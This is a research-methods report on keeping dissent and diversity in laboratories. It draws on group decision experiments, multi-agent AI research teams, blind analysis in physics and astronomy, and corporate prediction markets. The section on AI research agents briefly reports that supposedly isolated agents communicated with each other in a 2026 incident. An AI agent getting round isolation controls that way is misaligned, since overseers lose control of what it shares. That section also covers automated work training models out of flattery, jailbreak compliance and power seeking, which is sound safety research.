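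An AI system can play devil's advocate without the risk to career and friendships that a person might face. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, tested one on 138 groups of three people, who used text chat to choose among three candidates for a faculty job in a hidden-profile task. OpenAI's GPT-5 followed the conversation and could summarize it, prompt a quiet member or suggest an alternative if the group seemed to be agreeing too quickly. It was not told which candidate was best. In a third of the groups it wrote to everyone, in another third it wrote to each member privately, and the rest had no AI system.

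All three members chose the best candidate in 26 of 46 groups (57%) with either version of the system, compared with 15 of 46 (33%) without it. Most participants who had the system received at least one devil's advocate message, but nearly all of them also received summaries, so the trial can't show how much the advocacy contributed. A group counted as correct only if its members were unanimous, and groups with the system were much more likely to vote unanimously, so some of the improvement may have come from helping people agree.

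In a larger trial, *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025), 1,475 people in 281 groups had to choose a city for a sporting event, again with a hidden profile. An AI facilitator that did not play devil's advocate got people to share more information, but neither it nor a human facilitator significantly improved the final decisions. The two trials also used different models and tasks, so comparing them cannot show whether advocacy made the difference in the 2026 trial.

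Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, studied what happens to a junior person who disagrees. They randomly assigned 96 people to 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". Every group worked once without AI and once with one of two systems. The first system regularly posted its own counterarguments. The second also let the junior send it private objections, which it rephrased and posted as its own. The seniors couldn't tell which messages came from a person.

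The first system improved the atmosphere and people's satisfaction. The second led juniors to participate more, but they felt less safe and less satisfied, although it was meant to protect them. This is possibly because they had to watch the seniors dismiss their ideas as coming from a machine and could not defend them without revealing themselves. Only about a dozen juniors used each system. The seniors also had no power over anyone's real career, so an employee who fears the boss might value the anonymity more. Still, a laboratory should not assume that passing objections through an AI system gives staff freedom to object.

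### Putting dissenters on a laboratory's committees

These experiments suggest that it is better to choose people who already disagree than to assign someone the role of devil's advocate. Private scoring makes such people easy to find. In the pretest of the pilot task, 11% of people favored the best candidate when they had only partial information. If a similar share of a laboratory's staff favored the best approach, a random committee of three would include at least one of them about 30% of the time, and a random poll of 20 would about 90% of the time. The director wouldn't know which dissenter was right, but the pilot experiment suggests that even a mistaken one is useful.

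Choosing dissenters helps only if they speak up. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues recommend forming committees with several different views rather than a large majority and one objector, because a lone objector faces more pressure to conform. They also recommend that leaders invite participation instead of directing the discussion. A research director could, for example, speak last.

Genuine dissent also has drawbacks. UIC Business' *The Myth of Productive Conflict* describes an updated meta-analysis in which all types of team conflict, including conflict over the task itself, harmed performance. The students in the pilot experiment already disagreed when they met, and they parted after an hour or two, whereas researchers who lose an argument have to keep working with the people who won it. A laboratory may therefore want to reserve deliberately divided committees for major decisions, such as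 whether to end an approach, rather than use them in daily work.

If a committee's members are fixed and all agree, a devil's advocate is probably better than nothing, especially if the members are used to frank criticism and the advocate has time to prepare. In an interview with Schlitz, *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth describes an investment firm, Finchwood Capital, that requires a written case against each purchase after it has decided to buy. The writer spends several days on the case and has to answer questions about it. Nemeth considers this about as close as an organization can get to genuine dissent without a dissenter, though this is her judgment rather than an experimental result. A laboratory could try the same exercise before it drops an approach, by having someone spend several days writing the case for keeping it.

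## Experiments with teams of AI research agents

Some laboratories now give part of their research to AI agents, which are language models that work for hours or days, writing code, running experiments and choosing what to try next. Agents that are copies of one model share their training and differ only in their instructions and in what they have seen, so separating them may create less diversity than separating people would.

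### Copies of one model choose alike

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes AI agents making similar choices. When 30 agents started building a game at the same moment, 18 of them chose the same name for their branch of the code. In another team, where each agent had to create something impressive, over half built either a ray tracer, which renders images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. They could have sent messages to avoid this overlap. Agents with similar projects also ran into similar failures. Anthropic expects agents with different backgrounds to vary more.

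He, Kuhlman and Deng (2026), in *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments*, measured how much such similarity limits exploration. In each game, 16 copies of an OpenAI model searched a grid of 101 by 101 cells for the highest payoff. Each agent picked one cell per round for 15 rounds and saw the choices and payoffs of three others. Of 7,680 first choices, 7,677 were the center cell, so in almost every game the whole group learned the payoff of only one cell in the first round.

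Adding one sentence that told agents to choose their first cell at random raised the average payoff by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. Changing who was connected to whom made a difference of less than 3 points. The agents chose a cell close to a neighbor's previous choice 77% to 86% of the time, compared with 54% for people in an earlier version of the game, and the agents' copying was only weakly related to their payoffs. These results come from one model and one simple task.

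Rerunning a whole project may not add variety. In one case, two teams of agents built on different Claude models were given the same open-ended assignment, and both came up with the same unusual main piece of evidence, though nobody had suggested it. Agreement between such teams is therefore weak confirmation, like agreement between reviewers who have all read the same report.

### Assigning different starting directions

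*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) tested a remedy on a real research problem. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 had to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. They were scored on the share of the performance gap recovered, where 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct labels. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23.

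Each agent worked in its own computing environment but could post findings to a shared forum and download the others' code. In one condition, all nine started from the same prompt. In the other, each also got a different, deliberately vague direction, such as using interpretability tools (which examine a model's internal workings) or reweighting the training data.

To track diversity, the researchers had Claude sort every proposed idea into one of eleven families of methods, and then calculated the Shannon entropy of the agents' distribution over these families:

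*H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ*

Here pᵢ is the share of agents working on family i. Entropy is zero when all agents work on the same family and rises as they spread out more evenly. Raising 2 to the power of H gives the number of equally popular families that would have the same entropy.

| How nine agents divide among families | Entropy | Equivalent number of families |
|---|---|---|
| All nine in one | 0 bits | 1 |
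| Six, two and one | 1.22 bits | 2.3 |
| Three in each of three | 1.58 bits | 3 |
| Each in a different one | 3.17 bits | 9 |

Agents without assigned directions soon concentrated on a few families of methods, such as training the model on its own outputs. When the agents were assigned directions, they stayed spread out, improved faster and recovered 0.97 of the gap after five days and 800 hours of combined work. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the team without directions still reached almost triple the human baseline, which would be a little under 0.69 of the gap.

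The forum stayed open in both conditions, so this result supports assigning different starting points while leaving communication open, but it does not test isolation. The same arrangement also looked best in the models of researchers choosing between methods. Only one team of nine worked under each condition, so chance may explain some of the difference. The directions may also have helped by pointing agents to good ideas rather than by keeping their work different. A third team whose agents each received the full list of directions would help separate these explanations.

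Vague starting ideas seem to help. In development runs, Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, and the agents made much slower progress. The pool was skewed toward a few kinds of ideas, and agents committed to ideas they would otherwise have dropped after early tests. The high score is also weak evidence of practical value so far. When Anthropic applied the agents' most effective method to Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, the improvement was not statistically significant.

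### How long assigned differences last

In an August 2026 follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner found less support for assigning starting points. They used teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents to train small models out of faults such as flattering users or stating falsehoods under pressure. They also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers and started one run from each. The agents did about as well in these runs as in 30 others where they chose their own direction.

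Chen and colleagues tested diversity directly for one fault, obeying harmful requests disguised by a "jailbreak". Seven teams received no human idea, seven received one idea that all five agents shared, and seven received five different ideas, one per agent. Entropy, measured over each stretch of eleven consecutive methods, had a possible maximum of 3 bits. It began at 1.9 bits with different ideas and 1.5 with a shared one, but the difference disappeared within about 20 methods. In the second half of the runs, it was near 0.4 bits for all three kinds of team. The teams without human ideas finished with the highest average score, though the differences were within the margin of error.

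Several differences between the two studies could explain this. The August agents had to start by faithfully implementing detailed proposals, whereas the April agents received vague directions to develop themselves. The August agents also all read the same literature survey, and on most faults they settled on the method that dominated it. On flattery, for instance, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-flattering answers.

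This convergence was not necessarily premature, since teams that explored more broadly did not score higher across the ten faults. Teams made about 80% of their total improvement in the first quarter of a run, when diversity was greater, but early gains are usually easier, so diversity may not have caused them. Assigned starting points may matter less when a well-known method already works and every attempt gets a score within about an hour.

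An organization that wants lasting differences probably has to enforce them throughout the project. Chen and colleagues tried this by letting an agent train a method only if another model rated it surprising enough. The winning methods became more novel, and they scored better than the unrestricted run on flattery and matched it on power seeking. In separate tests with simulated conversations, the novel method was much safer on power seeking but worse on flattery. There was only one restricted run for each fault, so these results only suggest that such a rule need not hurt performance.

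### Isolated and communicating agents

Chen and colleagues also removed the forum in one run, so that five agents worked on flattery without seeing each other's results. The best method closed 17.1% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score, versus 23.3% with the forum. They consider this only suggestive, because repeated runs under the same rules differed by more than these 6.2 percentage points.

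*AutoScientists* (2026) shows that isolating identical agents can waste work. Six isolated agents tried to improve the training of a small language model. Five of them found the same first improvement within their first two experiments, and about a third of the budget went on duplicated work. Only then did the agents that made further progress take different paths, but their programs were incompatible, and without shared files nobody could combine them. The best isolated result was slightly worse than the full system's.

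In a larger comparison, Anthropic had 45 agents with a shared forum look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects, and compared them with independent agents that each searched an assigned section of the projects' core code. The coordinating agents found 266 flaws and the independent ones found 21. But the coordinating agents used 27 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes), compared with 6.5 million for the independent agents, and about half of the 266 flaws were outside the core code. Within the core code, the two methods used a similar number of tokens per flaw. Both methods found 12 of the same flaws, so the coordinating agents missed 9 of the 21 that the independent agents found. A laboratory that needs thorough coverage might use both methods.

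*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis et al., 2026) compared teams of communicating agents with the best of the same number of independent agents. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, teams of five copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed a game in 8.0% of attempts, compared with 2.2% for the best of five independent agents. Matching the team would have taken 33 independent agents. The gain came from four of the 25 games, and the independent agents did better at low budgets, before the benefits of communication had made up for the effort of coordinating.

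The same researchers had agents compress a program that recognizes handwritten digits. Four communicating agents got it down to 1,957 bytes in 96 hours, while the best of the independent agents reached 3,160. Early on, one agent found a good design, and the other three adopted it within ten minutes and then worked on different parts of it. Later, one agent had a 1,993-byte version when the team's best was 1,970. It combined its version with another agent's design, which led to the final 1,957-byte program. A rule that ended every line of work once it fell behind would have prevented that combination.

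These teams had instructions meant to keep them from converging too early. Each agent had to claim an approach no other agent had claimed, could adopt a colleague's approach only after seeing a clearly better result, and then had to keep at least one meaningful variation of its own. The comparison therefore shows the benefit of communication combined with these rules. The agents could also check each other's progress against a clear score. On a set of programming tasks where partial progress was hard to judge, two communicating agents did no better than two independent ones.

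Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight of Teamwork*, varied how agents communicated. Teams of five agents had ten rounds to find equations that fit data. The agents worked independently, in a ring where each read the previous agent's answer, in a star where one agent exchanged answers with all the others, or in a complete network where every agent was connected to every other. The table shows how many different equation forms a team typically proposed, and how its accuracy compared with that of independent agents over 100 problems. Accuracy is on a logarithmic scale, so a difference of −1 means ten times the error.

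| Pattern | Median number of forms | Average difference in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 8.5 | – |
| Complete | 7 | +0.10 (not significant) |
| Star | 5 | +0.03 (not significant) |
| Ring | 2 | −0.33 |

The ring did best in Zollman's model but worst here, possibly because these agents took turns, so a single answer could pass around the whole ring in one round instead of reaching only two neighbors. The experiment used a small, older model that fitted most of the problems poorly, so the ranking may not hold for stronger agents.

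These accuracy figures assume that the team submits the answer from any round that best fits the training data. When Shi and colleagues allowed only answers from the last round, the complete network did 0.75 worse than independent agents. This suggests teams in constant contact found good answers and then moved away from them. A laboratory can avoid this loss by keeping every candidate answer and choosing among them at the end.

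Agents that can communicate freely may still fail to pass on important facts. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a hidden-profile task, in which the facts needed to choose between two options were split among the agents. Groups of its Mythos 5 model chose the right option about 85% of the time, but groups of its other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. As in human groups, agents either kept decisive facts to themselves or didn't press them once the others had agreed on an option.

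A laboratory that wants to isolate its agents has to verify that they cannot communicate, because supposedly isolated agents communicated in a 2026 incident.

### Island methods

Evolutionary program search uses a form of intermittent communication. *EvoMaestro* (2026) explains that these systems keep a population of programs, have a language model modify some of them, score the results and repeat. Many divide the population into "islands" that evolve separately, and some occasionally move programs between islands. A program that scores highest early on can then dominate its own island without immediately displacing the alternatives on other islands.

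Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) periodically emptied the half of its islands whose best programs scored lowest, and restarted each from a copy of the best program on a surviving island. These resets moved computing power away from stuck lines of work, but they also replaced independent lines with descendants of the current best programs. AlphaEvolve, FunSearch's 2025 successor, also used islands. In *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system of the same kind, islands periodically exchange their best programs.

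Some systems do more to preserve diversity. In *CUCo* (2026), the model writes a different starting program for each island, using different instructions each time. This is the evolutionary version of assigned starting directions. *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (2026) describes OpenEvolve, another open-source system, which keeps a grid of past programs sorted by features and shows the model a sample from it. Each place in such a grid holds the best program of its type, so an unusual program can survive even when its overall score is mediocre.

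The interval between exchanges has to suit the length of the project. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) shortened OpenEvolve's default interval from 50 generations to 10 because each island completed only about 60 generations in its experiments, so with the default the islands would have exchanged programs at most once. The choice of 10 was not based on a comparison of different intervals.

Island methods evaluate a program only by its score. Wen and colleagues argue that this can end a promising direction because of a technical failure, such as unstable training, that an agent could diagnose from the logs and fix. A laboratory that resets its weakest teams on a schedule runs the same risk, and could reduce it by having someone examine why each team failed before ending its work.

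Agents might be less similar to begin with if they used models from different developers. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) used six models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on a set of programming problems, with a rule that favored models whose changes had worked while still trying the others. The setup does not show whether the mixture helped, and such a rule can concentrate the work on one model. A fair test would compare a mixed team with an equally expensive team of copies of the best single model, since a mixed team usually includes some weaker models.

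## Blind analysis and separated teams in physics and astronomy

For decades, large scientific collaborations have withheld results from their own members, in projects that last years and on which careers depend. They do this mainly to stop people from steering an analysis toward the answer they expect. In a blind analysis, researchers settle and check their method before they can see the final result.

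### How expectations affect a measurement

Physicists often discard most of their data as background noise, and several rules for doing so may be equally defensible. Klein and Roodman (2005), in *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*, calculate what can happen if people choose the rules while watching the result. Suppose an experiment starts with 2,500 background events and applies ten rules, each of which should keep 90% of them. About 872 events should remain, with a typical chance variation of 30. If each rule keeps 1% more than it should, about 91 extra events remain. That excess is three times the typical variation and could pass for evidence of a new particle, though Klein and Roodman note that such a consistent bias is hard to produce in practice.

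Physicists also have to decide when to stop looking for mistakes. If they stop as soon as their result matches the accepted value, they leave in any mistakes that push it toward that value. Klein and Roodman think this is probably the most common bias in their field. Four measurements of the speed of light from the 1930s, for example, were about 17 kilometers per second too low.

To look for the bias more systematically, they compared about 80 published measurements of four quantities, such as the lifetime of the neutron, with the average accepted when each measurement appeared and with the average accepted in 2004. Chi-squared, the sum of the squared differences in units of the stated uncertainty, should be about 80 if the stated uncertainties are right. It was 131 for the earlier averages and 250 for the 2004 averages, so the measurements were closer to what physicists believed at the time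 than to the best later values.

Klein and Roodman chose the four quantities themselves and call the effect "not striking". Experiments that shared a flawed technique would also have clustered around a wrong value, even if the experimenters were unbiased. Results that agree too closely are another sign of bias. The measurements averaged to give one particle's lifetime had a chi-squared of 4.5, where about 13 would be normal. A value that low would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. *Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics* reports a similar pattern in results from two particle colliders. Overcautious estimates of uncertainty could also explain such close agreement.

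If expectations did cause the clustering, working in separate laboratories didn't prevent it, because these physicists had all read the same published values.

### What physicists hide

The simplest method is a hidden offset. The KTeV experiment at Fermilab, a US particle physics laboratory, used one to measure a small difference between matter and antimatter on which two earlier experiments disagreed. Its software displayed

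*displayed value = s × true value + C*

where C was a secret random number and s was secretly either 1 or −1. Suppose the true value is 20, C is −45 and s is −1, so the display shows −65. If a correction raises the true value by 3, the display falls to −68. The physicists can see how much the correction matters, but not whether it moves them toward either earlier result. KTeV had to reveal the sign early to estimate its uncertainties, but it removed the offset only a week before announcing the result.

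Experiments that look for rare events can hide the signal region, the part of the data where those events would appear. Physicists set their selection rules using the surrounding data, predict how much background the region contains, and only then look at it. This method requires them to know in advance where the signal would be.

When the result is a count, researchers can add false events or remove real ones. The Sudbury Neutrino Observatory in Canada did both, so its members couldn't work out the true count. Researchers can also develop their analysis on a small sample of the data and then apply it to the rest.

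Physicists disagree about whether an analysis may be changed after the reveal. *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020) considers an analysis fully blind only if the collaboration accepts the result without changing any step. Klein and Roodman would let physicists correct an obvious mistake if they disclose that they corrected it after the reveal, since there is no reason to publish a result known to be wrong.

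The psychologist Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter have called for wider use of blind analysis (Stanford News, 2015). MacCoun and Perlmutter (2015) argue that it also exposes researchers to unexpected patterns, which encourage creativity. Klein and Roodman are more worried that hiding data could make people miss something unexpected. They quote a physicist whose team focused on reducing background because an earlier experiment had suggested that a certain decay was extremely rare. The decay was about 100 times more common than the limit from that experiment, and the team could have seen it on the first day. Exploring part of the data openly reduces this risk.

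### The secret clock of the muon g-2 experiment

Fermilab's Muon g-2 experiment measured the magnetism of the muon, a heavy relative of the electron. An earlier experiment at Brookhaven National Laboratory had found a value that conflicted with theory, so confirming the conflict would have been exciting. The collaboration blinded its analysis twice:

1. In March 2018, Fermilab's *Why is the Muon g-2 Experiment Shifting Time?* explains, two Fermilab scientists outside the collaboration secretly set the clock that timed the measurements. Its normal frequency is 40 MHz, and they chose one between 39.997 and 39.999 MHz.
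2. Five teams analyzed the muon data, each with its own secret software offset on top of the clock's.
3. After each team had finished and other members had reviewed its work, the teams switched to a common secret offset and compared answers.
4. Once the whole analysis was final, the collaboration learned the clock's frequency. *Double Blinding Procedure for Muon g-2* states that this required unanimous agreement.

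The clock frequency could be anywhere in a range of 50 parts per million, about 400 times the final uncertainty of 127 parts per billion. Because each team had its own offset, teams could discuss methods for months without learning whether their answers agreed. This delayed the sharing of results without isolating the teams, and a laboratory could do the same wherever the result is a single number.

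Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues (2025) report in *Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 127 ppb* that the comparison under the common offset exposed minor problems in two of the seven analyses averaged for the final result. The teams fixed these problems while the true answer was still secret, which changed the values by a few parts per billion.

The collaboration revealed its results in three stages. In February 2021, two members opened an envelope during a teleconference (Magnetics Magazine, *Game Changer*). The second reveal took place at a meeting in Liverpool in July 2023 (Wright, *Mismatch with Standard-Model Predictions Reaches 5 Sigma*), and the third on 20 May 2025 (Lusiani, 2025).

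Blinding didn't prevent every error. *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2026) lists three corrections to the published results, including one for a wrong sign. Together they moved the 2023 result by 98 parts per billion, almost half its stated uncertainty. The collaboration settled these corrections before it revealed the last dataset, so nobody could choose them to make the old and new results agree.

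The final measurement of muon g-2 agrees with theory, mostly because the theoretical prediction changed. In 2020 theorists calculated the hardest part of the prediction from data on particle collisions. By 2025 those datasets conflicted, and the theorists relied instead on lattice calculations, which solve the underlying equations on a grid of points. CERN Courier's *Fermilab’s final word on muon g-2* (2025) describes the anomaly as severely undermined but not yet settled. Blind analysis made the measurement more trustworthy, but it couldn't show which calculation was right. Physicists could question the first calculation because other groups had kept developing the lattice approach.

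### LIGO's false signal

On 16 September 2010, the LIGO observatories in the United States and Virgo in Italy picked up what looked like gravitational waves from two merging objects. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence* (2011) describes how a small team sworn to secrecy had created the signal by moving the detectors' mirrors. The other researchers knew such tests might happen, but not when.

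*Gravitational Waves* (2012) reports that nearly everyone was soon convinced that the event was either real or a test. The collaboration still completed a full analysis and wrote up the results before the "opening of the envelope" in March 2011. Unlike a hidden offset, the exercise let the collaboration rehearse every step from a signal to a discovery claim, but it took an extreme amount of time and effort.

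The test contained mistakes. According to *Parameter estimation for compact binary coalescence signals* (2013), the signal had the wrong sign at both LIGO sites, and a software bug had set part of it to zero. Some of the puzzles the analysts worked on therefore came from these mistakes.

In an earlier test, the false signal arrived while the ground near one observatory was shaking, and a data-quality rule excluded that period from the main search. The analysts planned to check excluded periods for strong signals, but the organizers revealed the details before they did. The test therefore did not try out the procedure for following up such a signal, as *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence in LIGO and Virgo* (2010) acknowledges.

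### The Event Horizon Telescope's imaging teams

In 2017 the Event Horizon Telescope, a network of radio telescopes around the world, observed the black hole at the center of the galaxy M87. The telescopes are in only a few places on Earth, so the data have gaps and fit many different images. Astronomers fill the gaps in two main ways. CLEAN, the older method, builds an image from points of light, while regularized maximum likelihood (RML) searches for an image that fits the data and meets conditions such as smoothness.

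In 2018 the Event Horizon Telescope collaboration split the imaging work among four teams for seven weeks. According to *First M87 Event Horizon Telescope Results. IV* (2019), the teams could not discuss their images with each other, or even which telescopes seemed to have bad data, but each could process the data as it liked. Two teams focused on regularized maximum likelihood (RML) methods and two mainly used CLEAN. The teams also imaged other objects to test the procedure, and the collaboration had earlier practiced on artificial data for which it knew the true image.

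All four teams produced a ring about 40 millionths of an arcsecond across and brighter in the south. The ring's thickness and the distribution of light around it varied considerably between teams, so the collaboration could tell which features to trust. However, *Robustness and the Event Horizon Telescope* (2024) notes that trained astronomers could see signs of a ring in the data before anyone made an image, so the separate teams probably all expected one. Agreement between teams using different methods (CLEAN and RML) is more persuasive than agreement between teams using the same method.

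According to *Coloring Black Holes* (2026), the collaboration averaged three new images instead of picking a winning team. It produced them by running the algorithms again with settings chosen more mechanically, using two RML programs and one CLEAN program.

The Event Horizon Telescope collaboration used five separate teams to image the black hole at the center of the Milky Way. The teams already knew about problems in the data from earlier work, which made them less independent. As the deadline approached, the organizers learned that teams would not be comfortable submitting only one image. *First Sagittarius A\* Event Horizon Telescope Results. III* (2023) reports that the organizers let each team submit three. A laboratory that ends a period of separation by asking each team for a single answer may lose alternatives that the team still considers plausible.

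### Two permanent teams at CERN

ATLAS and CMS are two large detectors at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva. A separate collaboration of roughly 3,000 scientists runs each detector, and both collaborations search for the same particles. They share the accelerator, much of the theory and some of the software that simulates collisions, but their detectors use different magnets and sensors, and they analyze their data separately. Neither normally shows the other its results before they are ready for release.

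In July 2012 the ATLAS and CMS teams at CERN both announced a new particle, the Higgs boson, and their measurements of its mass agreed within their uncertainties. This agreement is strong evidence against a fault in one detector or one analysis, but it can't rule out an error in something the teams share, such as a theoretical calculation.

Chance can also mislead two independent teams. In December 2015 both teams reported a small excess of photon pairs at about the same energy, and theorists wrote hundreds of papers about a possible new particle. The excess disappeared in the larger dataset of 2016. Separating the teams hadn't prevented the false alarm, and only more data could resolve it.

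Each detector cost around 500 million Swiss francs in materials and required the work of thousands of people. However, the second detector also records more collisions. Using data up to 2012, ATLAS measured the Higgs mass to within 0.41 GeV and CMS to within 0.30 GeV, and combining their results narrowed this to 0.24 GeV. A second team is therefore less wasteful if both teams' data can eventually be combined. Two AI teams that train incompatible models would gain less from combining their work.

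### Seventy teams and one dataset

The physics teams all defined the quantity they were measuring in the same way. Teams can disagree much more when a question leaves more room for choice. In the NARPS project, Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues gave 70 teams the same brain scans of 108 people deciding whether to accept gambles (*Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, 2020). Each team independently tested the same nine hypotheses about brain activity and answered yes or no to each.

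No two teams used the same sequence of analysis steps. On average, a fifth of the teams disagreed with the majority on each hypothesis. For one hypothesis, about 37% of the teams reported an effect, so two teams picked at random would have disagreed nearly half the time. But most teams' maps of brain activity were similar, even when their answers differed. Much of the disagreement arose late in the analysis, when teams used their maps to decide whether each hypothesis was supported.

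A laboratory that drops an approach because one team reports failure may therefore be reacting to that team's choices. Before it stops the work, it could give the raw data from the failed trial to two or three other teams, without the first team's conclusion. Reanalysis usually costs much less than repeating a large experiment, but it would not help if the experiment itself was faulty. The teams should share their intermediate results as well as their conclusions.

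### Blinding and the choice of research directions

Blind analysis protects the interpretation of a result, but it is not enough to preserve exploratory diversity, because teams could interpret every result correctly and still all work on the same approach.

Blinding can still protect an unpopular approach from unequal scrutiny. Suppose two approaches are equally sound, and each has a 30% chance of having its first test spoiled by a bug. When the popular approach does badly, its team looks for a bug and finds it 80% of the time. When the unpopular one does badly, everyone accepts the result. The laboratory then wrongly rejects the popular approach 6% of the time and the unpopular one 30% of the time. If both teams have to finish looking for bugs before they see any scores, and still find 80% of them, the laboratory wrongly rejects each approach 6% of the time. The improvement would be smaller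 in practice, because a bad score is often the first sign of a bug.

A laboratory could adapt LIGO's method to measure premature convergence. It could disguise an approach that it knows works and submit it to internal review with a discouraging early result like those a common bug produces. The share of these proposals that reviewers reject would show how easily the laboratory drops good ideas. As at LIGO, staff should know that tests may occur, and someone should check the planted proposals carefully. Too many tests would waste reviewers' time and might lead them to suspect that real failures are fake.

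None of these physics procedures was tested under a manager who wanted to reassign half the staff after the first month. All the g-2 teams kept working until the secret offset was revealed, and a laboratory that adopted this method would also have to wait until the reveal before reassigning staff.

### Which AI evaluations could be blind

Comparisons between training methods are the easiest to blind. Someone outside the competing teams can give the finished models neutral labels. The evaluators then choose the test questions, scoring rules and grounds for excluding faulty runs before they learn which model came from which method. People who rate answers can work from the same labels, though they may recognize a model by its style.

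A secret offset works less well for a benchmark score because anyone who can see the individual answers can count the correct ones. The grading program would have to hide those answers too. A reserved test set works like a hidden signal region, as long as teams don't keep checking it. If they adjust their method after each check, they gradually fit it to the test set.

Other evaluations depend on people seeing what happened. Klein and Roodman doubt that any blind technique suits analyses in which people inspect events one by one, and reading an agent's transcript is a similar task. Even a reader who doesn't know which method produced the agent can see whether it succeeded. Engineers must also watch a training run's error rate to catch a failure before it wastes weeks of computing. Open-ended searches for unexpected behavior have no signal region to hide, because nobody knows in advance what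 to look for.

Tests for dangerous capabilities can be only partly blind, because hiding a warning sign could cause harm. In clinical trials, an independent board sees the results and can stop the trial if patients are at risk, while the researchers remain blind. An AI laboratory could likewise give a separate safety group immediate access to every score and the authority to intervene when a score exceeds a threshold fixed in advance. That group should have no say in which research approaches get funded.

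## Company and intelligence data on internal forecasting markets

An internal forecasting market shows staff a running estimate, expressed as a price, of how work will turn out, whereas a blind analysis hides the result until the work is finished. Companies and intelligence agencies have run such markets for years, so there are good records of how accurate the prices were. There is much less evidence on how the prices affected which projects people pursued.

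### How the scoring rule sets a price

In an ordinary market, a trade needs a buyer and a seller who agree on a price, and a company with a few dozen traders often lacks one or the other. Many internal markets therefore use an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade. The economist Robin Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, described a widely used pricing method. It relies on a cost function, which *LMSR Implementation Notes* (2010) sets out:

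*C(q) = b ln(Σ exp(qᵢ/b))*

Here qᵢ is the number of shares that traders hold in outcome i, and b is a constant the organizer chooses. Each share pays 1 if its outcome happens and nothing otherwise. A trade costs the amount by which it raises C. The price of outcome i is exp(qᵢ/b) divided by the sum of the same term for all outcomes, so the prices add up to 1.

Suppose b is 100 and a market opens on whether a prototype will pass its test. Nobody holds shares yet, so "yes" and "no" both cost 0.50. Someone then buys 50 "yes" shares. C rises from 69.315 to 97.408, so the purchase costs 28.09, and the price of "yes" rises to 0.62. The buyer gains 21.91 if the prototype passes and loses 28.09 if it fails, so the purchase makes sense for anyone who puts the chance of passing above 56%. A larger b makes prices move less with each trade but exposes the organizer to larger losses. With two outcomes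 and equal opening prices, the organizer can lose at most b ln 2, or about 69 here, however many people trade.

*Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) compared this scoring rule with direct trading between participants, using over 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions. The scoring rule gave more accurate forecasts, most clearly when there were few traders.

### Accuracy at three companies

*Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) analyzes markets at Google, Ford and a basic materials company, which the published version (2015) calls Firm X. Google's markets covered company goals such as launch dates and user numbers. Ford's covered weekly car sales and the appeal of possible new features, and Firm X's mostly covered outside events such as commodity prices.

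| | Google | Ford | Firm X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2005–2007 | 2010 | 2008–2013 |
| Markets | 270 | 149 | 1,345 |
| Traders | 1,465 | 902 | 57 |
| Reduction in squared error compared with experts | 27% | 26% | 8% to 9% |

Ford uses its experts' formal sales forecasts to plan production, so they are a serious benchmark for the market. But this comparison covers only 78 forecasts over 13 weeks, and the difference in accuracy is not statistically significant. Google and Firm X had no formal forecasts to compare with, so Cowgill and Zitzewitz used the ranges or thresholds that an expert had chosen when setting up each market. The experts may not have put much work into these choices.

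Prices in Google's internal markets were too optimistic. An earlier analysis, *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008), found that in markets with two outcomes, shares in the outcome that was better for Google traded at an average of 46% of their full value but were worth only about 20% in the end. The bias was strongest in markets on whether projects would finish on time, which a research laboratory would especially want to know. Project members, their friends and new employees tended to bet on good outcomes. Prices for good outcomes also rose by three or four percentage points after a 2% rise in Google's stock.

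Google's traders also overreacted to new information, pushing prices too far from their starting values. Both biases had essentially disappeared after two and a half years of questions that resolved every quarter, because experienced traders bet against them and unsuccessful traders tended to leave. If a laboratory's research bets take three years to resolve, its traders will have far fewer chances to learn.

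Ford's markets on new features produced the least accurate prices. Staff predicted whether each feature would win enough support in a focus group. Features with mixed support among employees had middling prices but almost never won enough focus-group support. These markets are the most similar to a choice between research approaches. However, the usable data cover only their first two weeks, so their accuracy might have improved with time.

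### What trading showed about who influences whom

Google's records also show that opinions spread among people who sat near each other. Cowgill and colleagues found that a trader was 12% to 20% more likely to be on the buying side of a trade in an outcome if a colleague sitting ten feet away already held shares in it. The effect weakened with distance, and people on different floors of one building traded no more alike than people in different cities.

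Google's US employees changed offices about every 90 days, which helped test whether sitting together made people trade alike or like-minded people tended to sit together. People traded like their current neighbors and those of three months earlier, but not like those they would sit near three months later. This suggests that sitting together caused the similarity. However, most of the questions were outside people's main jobs, and colleagues who discuss their own projects may influence each other over longer distances.

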